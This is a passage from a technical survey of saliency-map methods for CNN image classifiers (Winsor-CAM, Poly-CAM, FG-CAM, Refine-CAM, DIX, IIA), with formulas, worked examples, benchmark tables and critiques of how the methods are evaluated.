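The survey used photographs from only five classes, which ResNet-50 recognized particularly well, and took the ten most confident examples of each. It is therefore evidence of how the maps look to people when the images are easy to classify.

Singh and colleagues also use the maps to examine errors. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tape player as a projector with 94 percent probability. The maps for the two classes marked overlapping parts of the device, and some training images from the two classes looked alike.

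### Capped layer scores

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, combine Grad-CAM maps from all the convolutional layers and let the user adjust the weights. The name refers to winsorization, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with less extreme ones. The method starts from Grad-CAM's channel weights:

1. It averages the channel weights in each layer to obtain a layer score $\Gamma_l$. A layer with a negative average gets a score of zero and drops out.
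2. It finds the value $T_p$ at percentile $p$ of the positive scores, where the user chooses $p$, and lowers every higher score to $T_p$.
3. It rescales the positive scores with the formula below.
4. It enlarges the layer maps to the size of the largest one, multiplies each by its rescaled score and adds them up.

$$\tilde\Gamma_l = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\min(\Gamma_l,\,T_p)-\Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max}-\Gamma_{\min}}$$

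$\Gamma_{\min}$ and $\Gamma_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest positive scores before capping. Another version takes the largest channel weight in each layer instead of the average.

Suppose four layers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Three settings of $p$ give these weights:

| Percentile $p$ | Cap | Layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 |
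| 0 | 1 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |

A low percentile makes the weights equal, and no setting can give a layer more weight than one with a higher score. Deep layers tend to have the highest scores, so Wall and colleagues describe low percentiles, less precisely, as emphasizing early layers and high ones as emphasizing deep layers.

The layer score has two weaknesses. Positive and negative channel weights cancel in the average, so a layer with weights of +5 and −5 gets a score of zero and adds nothing to the combined map, even if its own map is strong. The score also depends on the scale of the layer's activations, which can change without affecting the network's output. In a ReLU network, halving a layer's activations and doubling the weights that follow leaves every output unchanged. The layer's gradients double and its Grad-CAM map stays the same, but its score doubles.

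Wall and colleagues tested six networks on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 that each contain a single class. They turned the maps into masks with an automatic threshold and measured how much the masks overlapped the object. They also tested the networks on PolypGen, a set of bowel images in which the target is a polyp. Their most detailed results are for DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

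The detailed results make it possible to separate the parts of the method. At $p = 0$, all layers with a positive score have the same weight, so comparing this setting with the plain average shows the effect of dropping layers. At $p = 100$, the layers have different weights but there is no cap. The table gives the average intersection over union (IoU) in percent for images that DenseNet-121 classified correctly:

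| Map | PASCAL VOC | PolypGen |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only (Grad-CAM) | 39.0 | 31.3 |
| Plain average of all layers | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| Equal weights, layers with zero scores dropped ($p=0$) | 44.2 | 32.5 |
| Weighted by score, no cap ($p=100$) | 44.3 | 34.4 |
| Best cap, same for all images | 44.5 | 34.8 |
| Best cap for each image | 46.8 | 36.7 |

Dropping layers added 1.4 points on PASCAL VOC and 6.0 on PolypGen. Capping the scores, the step the method is named after, added only 0.2 and 0.4 points when all images used the same setting. The larger gain in the last row comes from choosing the setting separately for each image, using the correct outline to judge the result.

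On PASCAL VOC, Winsor-CAM with any fixed setting still beat FullGrad, which reached 43.3 percent. The lead is small compared with the standard deviation between images, which was about 18 points. Wall and colleagues also report a lead over LayerCAM, which reached 39.2 percent, but they computed LayerCAM only at the final layer, without its fusion of maps from several layers.

### Whether a sum avoids Grad-CAM's failure in early layers

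Combi-CAM and Winsor-CAM both use Grad-CAM maps from layers where the formula works poorly. Adding such maps together does not correct their errors. In the segmentation tests by Dong and colleagues, the plain sum of the maps from all five blocks of VGG-16 scored lower than the map from the last block alone.

Wall and colleagues also found that, on PASCAL VOC, the plain average of all layers had a lower IoU than the last layer in five of the six networks. The largest drop was for EfficientNet-B0, from 39.8 to 28.0 percent. On PolypGen, the score for DenseNet-121 fell with every block added to the average, from 34.1 percent with the last block alone to 29.3 with two blocks, 27.3 with three and 26.5 with all layers.

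DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC is the exception, probably because its last convolution produces only 32 of the 1,024 channels that reach the classifier. A Grad-CAM map from that layer therefore omits most of the final features. Averaging the layers of the last block recovers many of these features, and this alone raised the IoU from 39.0 to 42.5 percent. Adding all the earlier blocks raised it by only another 0.3 points, so fine detail from early layers contributed little to the improvement over Grad-CAM.

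Other layers can help when the last one fails. For ResNet-50 on PolypGen, the last layer's map reached only 8.1 percent, while the average of all layers reached 26.6 percent. Relying on a single layer therefore has its own risk, but this result doesn't show which of the other layers caused the improvement.

Weighting layers or excluding some of them can limit the damage from poor ones. On PolypGen, Winsor-CAM gained more from dropping layers than it lost from averaging. But it chooses which layers to drop using a score computed from the same averaged gradients that make the early maps unreliable. Rebuffi and colleagues' results suggest that a more direct solution is to start with a formula that works in every layer, such as gradient times activation.

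### Choosing the weights by eye

Wall and colleagues present the adjustable percentile as an advantage for experts. A radiologist could look for broad anatomical regions and a developer for edges and textures. To estimate how well an expert could do, they tried 11 percentiles on every image and reported the best result.

They selected the best setting separately for each of four measures: IoU, the distance between the centre of the map and the centre of the object, and two tests of the network's response, insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the order the map ranks them. Deletion replaces the pixels with blurred ones in the same order. Both tests average the class probability over the process, and the average should be high for insertion and low for deletion. The best values for one image can come from four different maps, so the headline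 figures do not describe any single explanation.

Without this selection, the control gives no advantage on the tests of the network's response:

| DenseNet-121, PASCAL VOC | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Winsor-CAM, best percentile for each image | 0.656 | 0.197 |
| Winsor-CAM, fixed percentile | 0.636 to 0.643 | 0.208 to 0.215 |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.648 | 0.207 |
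| Last layer only | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| FullGrad | 0.588 | 0.251 |

The plain average slightly outperformed every fixed setting on both measures. Winsor-CAM's weights improved the overlap with the object but did not make the ranking of pixels more faithful to the network. Wall and colleagues published results for fixed percentiles only for DenseNet-121, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the other five networks depends on selecting the percentile.

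An adjustable map also lets users find the explanation they expect, even though the percentile they choose has no effect on how the network made its prediction. Among images that DenseNet-121 misclassified, selecting the best percentile gave an IoU of 31.6 percent with the true object, compared with 23.2 percent for Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues treat a low overlap as better in these cases and attribute the high values to the selection. In one of their examples, the network labelled a car as a boat. A user who adjusted the percentile until the map covered the car could conclude that the network had looked in the right place.

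Fixing the percentile on a separate set of images avoids this problem. On average, this lowers IoU only slightly, since all 11 settings scored between 44.1 and 44.5 percent on PASCAL VOC. Users can still compare several percentiles to see how the map depends on the layer weights, as long as they report the whole range and not just the map they like best.

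## Sharpening a coarse map with finer layers

In a weighted sum, every layer can add importance anywhere in the image, so an early layer can mark an edge in the background even when the last layer assigns no importance there. To prevent this, Poly-CAM, FG-CAM and Refine-CAM take the location of the class from the last layer's map and use earlier layers only to add detail inside the region it marks. Some methods sharpen the map without using early layers in this way. For example, Augmented Grad-CAM combines coarse maps from transformed copies of the image, and F-CAM trains an additional network to produce a full-resolution map (*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*).

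### Poly-CAM

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, use one layer for each grid size, which in VGG-16 is the last convolutional layer of each block. For each of these layers they compute a layer map $C_l$ with Grad-CAM's formula but different channel weights. They then combine the layer maps from the last layer $L$ downward:

$$P_L = C_L, \qquad P_l = N(C_l)\odot \mathrm{enlarge}(P_{l+1})$$

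The function $N$ normalizes each value by dividing it by the average over its group of fine cells, those under the same cell of the next coarser grid. In VGG-16, the program enlarges the 14 by 14 map to 28 by 28 and multiplies it by the normalized map from the fourth block of layers. It repeats these steps with the third, second and first blocks until the map is 224 by 224.

The normalization matters when activation strengths differ across the image. Suppose one coarse cell has an importance of 0.8 but lies over a faint part of the photograph, and another has an importance of 0.2 and lies over a high-contrast part. Each covers four fine cells. If every fine cell simply takes over the value of its coarse cell, the results are:

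| | Weakly activated block | Strongly activated block |
|---|---|---|
| Importance in the coarse map | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Values in the finer layer map | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 6, 2, 4, 4 |
| Product without normalization | 0.24, 0.08, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Finer values divided by their average | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Product with normalization | 2.4, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |

Without normalization, the first block averages 0.08 and the second 0.8, which reverses their order in the coarse map. With normalization, the first block again averages 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the finer layer determines only how importance is distributed within each block.

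The published formula does this less exactly, because it enlarges both the coarse map and the block averages by bilinear interpolation. If the two blocks are neighbours, a cell of the weak block that touches the strong one has an interpolated average of about 1.1 instead of 0.1. Its normalized value is about a tenth of what it should be, so faint regions next to bright ones lose much of the protection that normalization provides. A block whose values are all zero needs special handling to avoid division by zero.

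Englebert and colleagues compared maps with and without the normalization by eye but did not measure the difference numerically. Without normalization, importance concentrated on a few high-contrast spots, such as eyes and beaks, and sometimes spread to other objects, such as a diver next to a shark.

Computing the channel weights from masked images, as Score-CAM does, avoids the noise of shattered gradients. For each channel, the program records the class probability with only the channel's active area visible, then with that area hidden. If the probability is 0.9 for the original image, 0.4 for the active area alone and 0.6 with that area hidden, the main version gives the channel a weight of 0.4 + (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7. The five layers used from VGG-16 have 1,472 channels, so one map requires 2,944 masked images.

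A version that uses only the drop in probability marks more of the surroundings. In one photograph, its map for "barn" included part of a mountain. Englebert and colleagues explain that removing context can make the network less certain, even though context alone is not enough to identify an object.

They tested the main version on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better. "Single layer" means the map $C_l$ from that layer alone.

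| Finest layer used | VGG-16, Poly-CAM | VGG-16, single layer | ResNet-50, Poly-CAM | ResNet-50, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (last) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| First | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The recursion protects the map from the failure of early layers. In VGG-16, however, nearly all the improvement came from the first step, which refines the map from 14 by 14 to 28 by 28 cells. The three finer layers added only 0.01 to the score. In ResNet-50, the fourth layer alone scored as well as Poly-CAM with all five layers. LayerCAM scored 0.44 on VGG-16 and 0.35 on ResNet-50.

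### FG-CAM

Poly-CAM multiplies two maps without checking whether the active fine cells contributed to the coarse cell above them. FG-CAM, short for fine-grained CAM, traces those contributions through the network's weights. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, describe three steps:

1. Multiply each feature map of the last layer by its channel weight from Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or a similar method, but keep the channels separate.
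2. Pass these values down one layer at a time until they reach the chosen layer.
3. Add up the channels of that layer and set negative totals to zero.

The second step uses the same propagation rule as Relevance-CAM, which divides a unit's importance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. An input with a negative weight therefore receives no importance from that unit, however active the input is. In Poly-CAM, by contrast, a highly active cell could get the largest share of its block's importance even if it had reduced the activation of the unit above.

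At the pixels, where values can be negative after preprocessing, FG-CAM uses a different rule. With $b$ and $h$ for the lowest and highest possible pixel values, pixel $i$ receives a share of unit $j$'s importance in proportion to

$$w_{ij}x_i - w^+_{ij}\,b - w^-_{ij}\,h,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if positive and $w^-$ the weight if negative, and zero otherwise. This quantity is never negative. For pixel values between −2 and 2, a black pixel ($x=-2$) with a weight of −1 counts as 2 + 2 = 4. A black pixel can therefore receive importance even when the image encodes black as zero, unlike in gradient times input.

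Qiu and colleagues tested FG-CAM on a VGG-16 with batch normalization, again with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and insertion minus deletion:

| Grid of the map | Grad-CAM at that layer | LayerCAM at that layer | FG-CAM, starting from Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 0.285 | 0.466 | 0.506 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.109 | 0.448 | 0.498 |
| 56 × 56 | 0.064 | 0.429 | 0.494 |

As the grid becomes finer, Grad-CAM's score drops sharply, while FG-CAM's stays nearly the same and does not rise with the added detail. The comparison omits the 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map that FG-CAM starts from, so it does not show how much the propagation improved that map.

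The denoising variant cleans the values from the first step before passing them down. It arranges them in a table with 512 rows, one per channel, and 49 columns, one per position. It subtracts each row's average and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. It keeps only the largest 10 percent, about five patterns.

Denoising raised the share of importance inside a box around the object from 51 to 67 percent at the 14 by 14 grid. Subtracting the average probably accounts for part of the gain. If the values at four positions are 9, 2, 1 and 0, the first holds 75 percent of the total. After subtraction they are 6, −1, −2 and −3, and setting the negative values to zero leaves all the importance at the first position, although the ranking is the same. On the insertion and deletion tests, which use only the ranking, denoising lowered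 the score slightly, from 0.506 to 0.491. With Score-CAM as the starting point, the score rose from 0.480 to 0.485.

The propagation rule may limit how class-specific the fine detail can be. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed that applying this rule through many layers gradually erases differences in the starting values. For example, suppose one unit in each layer gives 70 percent of its importance to input A and 30 percent to input B, and a second unit does the reverse. If all the importance starts at the first unit, the split is 70 to 30 after one layer, 58 to 42 after two and 50.5 to 49.5 after five. Starting at the second unit gives almost the same split after five layers.

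This happens fastest in fully connected layers, which FG-CAM skips. Convolutions pass importance only to nearby positions, so their effect is slower and more local. The starting map can still determine which parts of the image receive importance, while the pattern within each part depends less and less on the class. Sixt and colleagues did not test FG-CAM, so the size of this effect in FG-CAM is unknown. Good scores in pixel-removal tests do not rule it out. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), a theoretical study of such rules, their maps can score well when parts of the image are covered and still be insensitive to randomized network weights.

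### Refine-CAM

Domeniconi and colleagues propose a simpler combination, Refine-CAM, which works with any method that produces a map for each layer. It enlarges the maps of the chosen layer $l$ and all deeper selected layers to the size of the image, multiplies them and rescales the result to the range from 0 to 1:

$$M_l = \prod_{l'\ge l} \mathrm{enlarge}(C_{l'})$$

The product acts like a logical AND, because a pixel keeps a high value only if its value is high in every layer. The effect grows with the number of layers. With five layers, a pixel at 0.8 in each ends up at 0.33 and one at 0.5 in each ends up at 0.03, so the ratio between them grows from 1.6 to more than 10. Refine-CAM has no local normalization, so weak activations in any layer lower a region's importance.

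An ablation compared the product with two other operators, the geometric mean and the inverse exponential mean. For $N$ maps, the inverse exponential mean is

$$\left[\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l'} e^{1/C_{l'}}\right)\right]^{-1},$$

which stays close to the lowest value. For the earlier pixel with scores of 0.8 and 0.1, it gives 0.11. The test used 100 ImageNet images and four networks, and the table shows average ARCC, a combined evaluation score for which higher is better.

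| Method that makes the layer maps | Product | Geometric mean | Inverse exponential mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| LayerCAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The standard deviations for Grad-CAM++ are about 0.3, five times the product's lead of 0.06. They measure how much individual results vary, not how uncertain the averages are, so the lead could still be real.

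The product and the geometric mean rank all pixels in the same order, so the product's lead over the geometric mean must come from the values themselves. ARCC is higher for compact maps, and the product pushes moderate values towards zero. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that the product filters noise more effectively. But in another example from their paper, raising every value of a map to the power 1/8 lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63 without changing the order of the pixels. A user who wants to know only which pixels matter most can use either operator.

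In the main experiment, with 1,000 images, refining the shallowest layer's Grad-CAM++ map raised ARCC from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 and from 0.22 to 0.27 on VGG-11. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks, possibly because its maps are already sparse and multiplying them makes them sparser. All these comparisons use the shallowest layer's unrefined map as the baseline, so they do not show whether the refined map is better than the last layer's map.

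### Errors in the coarse map

All three methods assume that the last layer's map locates the class correctly. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this assumption with a VGG-type network that cannot use the bottom 24 percent of an image. They permanently set to zero all weights connecting the lowest nine of the last layer's 14 rows to the classifier. The network still classified 66.5 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5 percent without this restriction.

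They then used images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the invisible part. They measured error as the square root of the sum of squared map values in the invisible part, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A uniform map would score 49 percent. On the first of two sets of 100 images, the averages were 22.7 percent for Grad-CAM, 28.8 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 19.9 percent for Score-CAM. These methods use one weight per channel, so a channel that supports the class at the visible animal also marks the invisible one.

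Finer layers cannot correct this mistake, because their filters respond to both animals. Poly-CAM's normalization would preserve the lower animal's share of the importance, and FG-CAM would pass that share down to the pixels in the same area. Refine-CAM could remove the animal only if some other layer gave it a low value. The likely result is a sharp outline of an animal that had no influence on the prediction, which looks more convincing than a coarse blob in the same place.

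HiResCAM, which weights each position separately, scored zero on this test, but its map was empty over the bottom 61 percent of the image, including 37 percent that the network could use. The last layer's active units lie higher up, but their receptive fields reach down into this area. Poly-CAM and Refine-CAM multiply maps, so neither could restore the empty region. FG-CAM could partly restore it if it started from HiResCAM's values, because it passes importance to all of a unit's inputs, including those outside the unit's own cell.

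Refine-CAM also cannot restore a region where a finer layer is zero, and Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot recover regions that the original maps omit. The plain interior of a black coat may produce almost no activation in an early layer, even if the last layer correctly marks the whole coat. Each additional layer increases this risk, just as it adds false marks when maps are combined by taking their maximum. Poly-CAM's normalization protects a faint block as a whole, but it still moves the block's importance to any edges inside it.

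### Fine detail and image edges

Early filters respond to edges whether or not the class depends on them. A filter with weights −1 and 1, applied to a row of pixels with values 2, 2, 7 and 7, gives 0, 5 and 0. Multiplying a coarse map by this output moves importance to the edge. The resulting map would show the object's outline even if the network recognized the object by its colour.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the parameter-randomization test, which exposed this problem in Guided Grad-CAM, an earlier method that multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. When the researchers replaced the trained weights of Inception V3 with random ones, layer by layer from the top, Grad-CAM's maps changed but Guided Grad-CAM's did not. The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM's maps therefore could not have come from what the network had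 learned.

A network with a single 3 by 3 filter illustrates why gradient maps can resemble the output of an edge detector. The gradient at a pixel depends on which ReLUs around it are active. That pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at an edge, even if the filter's weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) argues that gradient times input fails the test of randomizing a network's weights because it multiplies the gradient by the image. Early activations, unlike the image, depend on learned weights, but random filters also respond to edges.

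*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites criticism that the test's outcome depends on the data. In the cited work, guided backpropagation passed a reformulated version of the test.

Poly-CAM passed the original test on visual inspection. Its maps stopped distinguishing between classes soon after randomization began at VGG-16's last layer, and they lost more features as it reached earlier layers. This further loss suggests that some of the detail depends on learned weights. However, randomizing later layers also changes the coarse map and all the channel weights, so the test does not isolate the effect of the early filters.

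The numerical tests leave the same doubt. Englebert and colleagues replaced pixels with slightly blurred ones. Blurring hardly changes smooth areas, so a map that ranks edges first restores more missing information per pixel, whatever the network relied on. This could explain part of Poly-CAM's rise from 0.42 to 0.46 on VGG-16.

A better control would keep the coarse map and replace the early layers with an ordinary edge detector, which does not depend on the network. If the scores stayed the same, the added detail would reflect only the edges in the image. None of the papers on the three methods reports this comparison.

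Some examples suggest that Poly-CAM does more than trace edges. In a photograph of oranges with a smile drawn on them, it marked the fruit and left out the smile, although the smile's lines have strong edges. It also marked the spots of a spotted salamander. Blurring only the spots and checking whether the class score changes would show whether the network used them. The same test applies to other fine detail in a map.

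This distinction matters most when the evidence consists of edges. Englebert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect abnormalities in bone X-rays, and on one image Poly-CAM marked the bone fragment and the breaks in the bone's surface. A physician would look for these signs, but an edge detector would mark them too. A ResNet-50 trained the same way classified an X-ray without a fracture as abnormal, apparently because it showed a plaster cast.

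## Integrating gradients through hidden layers

FullGrad, LayerCAM and most of the other methods covered so far compute gradients only at the image they explain, where saturation can leave an important input with a gradient of zero. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of images that lead up to the one being explained. Two 2023 methods, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) and Deep Integrated Explanations (DIX), extend this averaging to hidden-layer activations.

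### The path from baseline to image

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a baseline image $x_0$, usually black, to the image $x$. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-x_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With a black baseline, the images along the path are darker copies of the original. The integral averages the gradient over them. In the saturation example $S = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full score of 1.

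The attributions add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x_0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Programs approximate the integral with an average over equally spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the usual 20 to 300 steps give a result within 5 percent of the integral, and they advise users to check the sum of the attributions against $S_c(x)-S_c(x_0)$ and add steps if the two don't match closely.

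The user has to choose the baseline, and each choice has a drawback. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024) point out in *BEE* that a black baseline misses black objects, while a blurred copy of the image favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Another option is a uniform baseline of random pixel values. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) found that integrated gradients did better with a uniform baseline than with a zero baseline, even though the test removed patches by setting them to zero.

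The straight-line path is also a choice, since other paths give attributions with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove that the method is unique under other sets of axioms.

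Some noise remains after averaging. According to Wang and colleagues, the prediction often rises sharply early on the path and then levels off, but gradients from the flat part still contribute a noticeable share of the attributions.

### Deep Integrated Explanations

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Integrated Explanations*, apply the path integral to the part of the network above a hidden layer, with that layer's activations as the input. Let $A$ be the activations of layer $l$, $B$ a baseline for them, and $S^l$ the class score as a function of that layer. Then

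$$S(x)-S^l(B) = \sum_i (A_i-B_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S^l}{\partial A_i}\big(B+t(A-B)\big)\,dt.$$

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) had already extended integrated gradients to hidden layers, using the curve that the activations follow as the input moves from the baseline to the image. DIX uses a straight line between activations, which is simpler but may pass through activations that no image produces.

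The baseline $B$ fills each channel with that channel's lowest value. After a ReLU this is usually zero, meaning that the filter did not find its pattern. This is arguably a better representation of missing information than a black pixel. DIX then makes its map in five steps:

1. It interpolates between $B$ and $A$ in ten steps and computes the gradient of the class score at each one.
2. It multiplies each gradient by the interpolated activations and averages the products over the ten steps.
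3. It multiplies the result by $A-B$.
4. It averages the channels and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.
5. It averages the maps of the last two layers (DIX2) or the last three (DIX3).

Plain integrated gradients omits the multiplication in step 2. In a region where the gradient $g$ is constant and the baseline is zero, it gives an activation $A_i$ the value $gA_i$, while DIX gives it about $\tfrac12gA_i^2$. DIX therefore gives strong activations much more weight. Like Winsor-CAM's layer scores, the DIX map also depends on the scale of the activations. If a layer's activations double and the weights that follow halve, its DIX map doubles, and so does its influence on the average.

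### Iterated Integrated Attributions

DIX computes a separate path for each layer, always starting from the activations of the original image. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) introduces IIA, which places one path inside another. The two-level version, IIA2, interpolates both the image and the last layer before the classification head.

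For each fraction $a$ of the way from the baseline to the image, the network produces last-layer activations $U_a$. The program then interpolates between the channel minimums $R_a$ and these activations, with $V_{a,b} = R_a+b(U_a-R_a)$. The map is

$$M = \int_0^1 (U_a-R_a)\odot\left(\int_0^1 V_{a,b}\odot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial V_{a,b}}\,db\right)da.$$

With ten steps per level, the nested integrals become an average over 100 combinations of $a$ and $b$. IIA3 also interpolates the second-to-last layer, which adds a level between the two and gives 1,000 combinations. Averaging the channels and enlarging the grid turns the result into a pixel map.

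Both versions compute the final gradient at the last convolutional layer, so the map has that layer's resolution, even though the outermost path runs through the image. In ResNet-101 this is 7 by 7, coarser than the 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map from VGG-16. The inner path also adds little in this network, because only average pooling and one linear layer follow, so the score's gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every inner step. If the method explains the score rather than the probability, the ten inner steps only replace each activation with roughly half its square, as in DIX.

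### Completeness

Using several layers does not by itself break completeness in DIX. With plain gradients, the attributions in each layer add up to $S(x)-S^l(B)$, so averaging them over layers gives a total of the score minus the average baseline score. Averaging the channels and enlarging the grid multiply each layer's total by a roughly known factor, which a program could correct for.

Because DIX multiplies by the activations an extra time, its attributions no longer add up to the units' total contribution. Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 4, a baseline of zero and a constant gradient of 1. Integrated gradients gives them 2 and 4, which add up to their contribution of 6. With ten steps, DIX gives them 2.2 and 8.8, which add up to 11.

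Nesting the paths in IIA causes a further loss. Even with plain gradients, the inner integral accounts for the score of a darkened image, and the outer integral averages over these images. In a ReLU network without biases, with zero baselines, the total would be half the score of the real image.

An ablation of DIX suggests that this loss matters little in practice. When plain gradients replaced the products, DIX3 did slightly worse on all eight evaluation measures on ResNet-101. Insertion, for example, fell from 48.91 to 47.88. This agrees with Grabska-Barwińska's conclusion that completeness has little effect on map quality.

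### Computing cost

With $n$ steps, integrated gradients needs $n$ gradient calculations, and nested paths need $n^2$ or $n^3$. FullGrad needs one. The table uses ten steps per level:

| Method | Forward passes starting at the pixels | Gradient calculations | Where the gradients stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 1 | 1 | Pixels |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 10 | Pixels |
| DIX2 | 1 | 20 | One of the last two layers |
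| DIX3 | 1 | 30 | One of the last three layers |
| IIA2 | 10 | 100 | Last layer |
| IIA3 | 10 | 1,000 | Last layer |

The large gradient counts for IIA overstate how much computation it needs, because each gradient passes only through the classification head. IIA3 also needs 100 partial forward passes from the second-to-last layer to the last. Barkan and colleagues argue that a graphics processor can handle all the combinations in one batch, which would make IIA about as fast as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. The last layer of ResNet-101 has about 100,000 activations, so 1,000 copies take up only about 0.4 gigabytes. Batching reduces the running time but not the number of calculations, and IIA3 would need 125,000 gradients at 50 steps per level.

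### The developers' comparisons

Both papers tested their method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-101, DenseNet-201, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base and two vision transformers. The table shows results for ResNet-101's predicted class. The first two measures black out pixels in steps of 10 percent and track whether the prediction stays the same, while insertion and deletion track the class probability.

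| Method | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 45.66 | 17.24 | 39.87 | 13.49 |
| FullGrad | 54.81 | 18.06 | 42.68 | 14.64 |
| LayerCAM | 53.52 | 17.92 | 46.11 | 14.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.41 | 17.82 | 48.14 | 13.97 |
| IIA2 | 56.29 | 16.62 | 48.01 | 13.18 |
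| IIA3 | 56.63 | 16.19 | 49.12 | 12.74 |
| DIX2 | 56.28 | 15.69 | 48.09 | 12.84 |
| DIX3 | 57.13 | 17.11 | 48.91 | 13.36 |

IIA3 and DIX3 beat FullGrad and LayerCAM on all four measures, but their lead over Grad-CAM is at most 1.6 points. IIA2 and DIX2 fall slightly behind Grad-CAM on two of the measures. IIA3 and DIX3 have a larger lead on ConvNeXt. When the least important pixels were removed first, IIA3 scored 57.19 and DIX3 55.23, compared with 54.12 for LayerCAM, 52.86 for Grad-CAM and 52.06 for FullGrad. On DenseNet-201, these five methods all scored between 56.79 and 58.25.

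The papers also compared the maps with object outlines. On PASCAL VOC 2012 with ResNet-101, the mean intersection over union was 53.68 percent for IIA3, 51.58 percent for DIX3 and 49.44 percent for Grad-CAM. These tests included only the best earlier methods, so they left out FullGrad and LayerCAM.

Other ablations concern the choice of layers. Adding the second-to-last layer to DIX improved all eight measures on ResNet-101, while adding a third layer improved four and worsened four. Multiplying the two layer maps instead of averaging them made all eight worse. An IIA2 variant that used the 14 by 14 grid of the second-to-last layer improved the deletion score from 12.82 to 10.32 (lower is better). However, masking the background with this variant's map raised the class probability in only 21.1 percent of images, down from 45.2 percent.

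The developers of IIA and DIX ran all these comparisons themselves, and the two papers are not independent. They report almost identical results for the ten earlier methods, so the DIX paper appears to reuse the IIA paper's numbers. *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* describes LayerCAM by its single-layer formula and leaves out the fusion of several layers.

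When only the last layer is interpolated, the published formulas for IIA and DIX are the same, but on ResNet-101, with the most important pixels removed first, this version scored 21.76 in the IIA paper and 17.47 in the DIX paper. The IIA score is for the correct class and the DIX score for the predicted class, but this choice changed every method's score in the main IIA table by less than half a point. The implementations probably differ in a way the formulas do not show. The 4.3-point gap is larger than any lead over Grad-CAM in the table above.

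Both methods passed parameter randomization on VGG-19. Grad-CAM passes this test too, so it does not separate the new methods from a simpler one.

### Later and independent tests

BEE, a 2024 method from the same group, replaces the fixed baseline with one drawn from a learned mixture of black, blurred, random and other baselines. It generates several maps at several layers and keeps the one that scores best on the chosen evaluation measure. Barkan and colleagues report that it beats 13 other methods on eight measures. But the selection uses the same measure as the test, so a higher score is partly a result of the selection itself. The same problem arises when Winsor-CAM's percentile is chosen separately for each image.

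*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes four new measures, including one for questions such as why a network chose "sports car" over "convertible". It is calculated by removing the pixels marked by the saliency map and recording how the gap between the two class probabilities changes. Three of the four authors also developed IIA, so this is not an independent test either.

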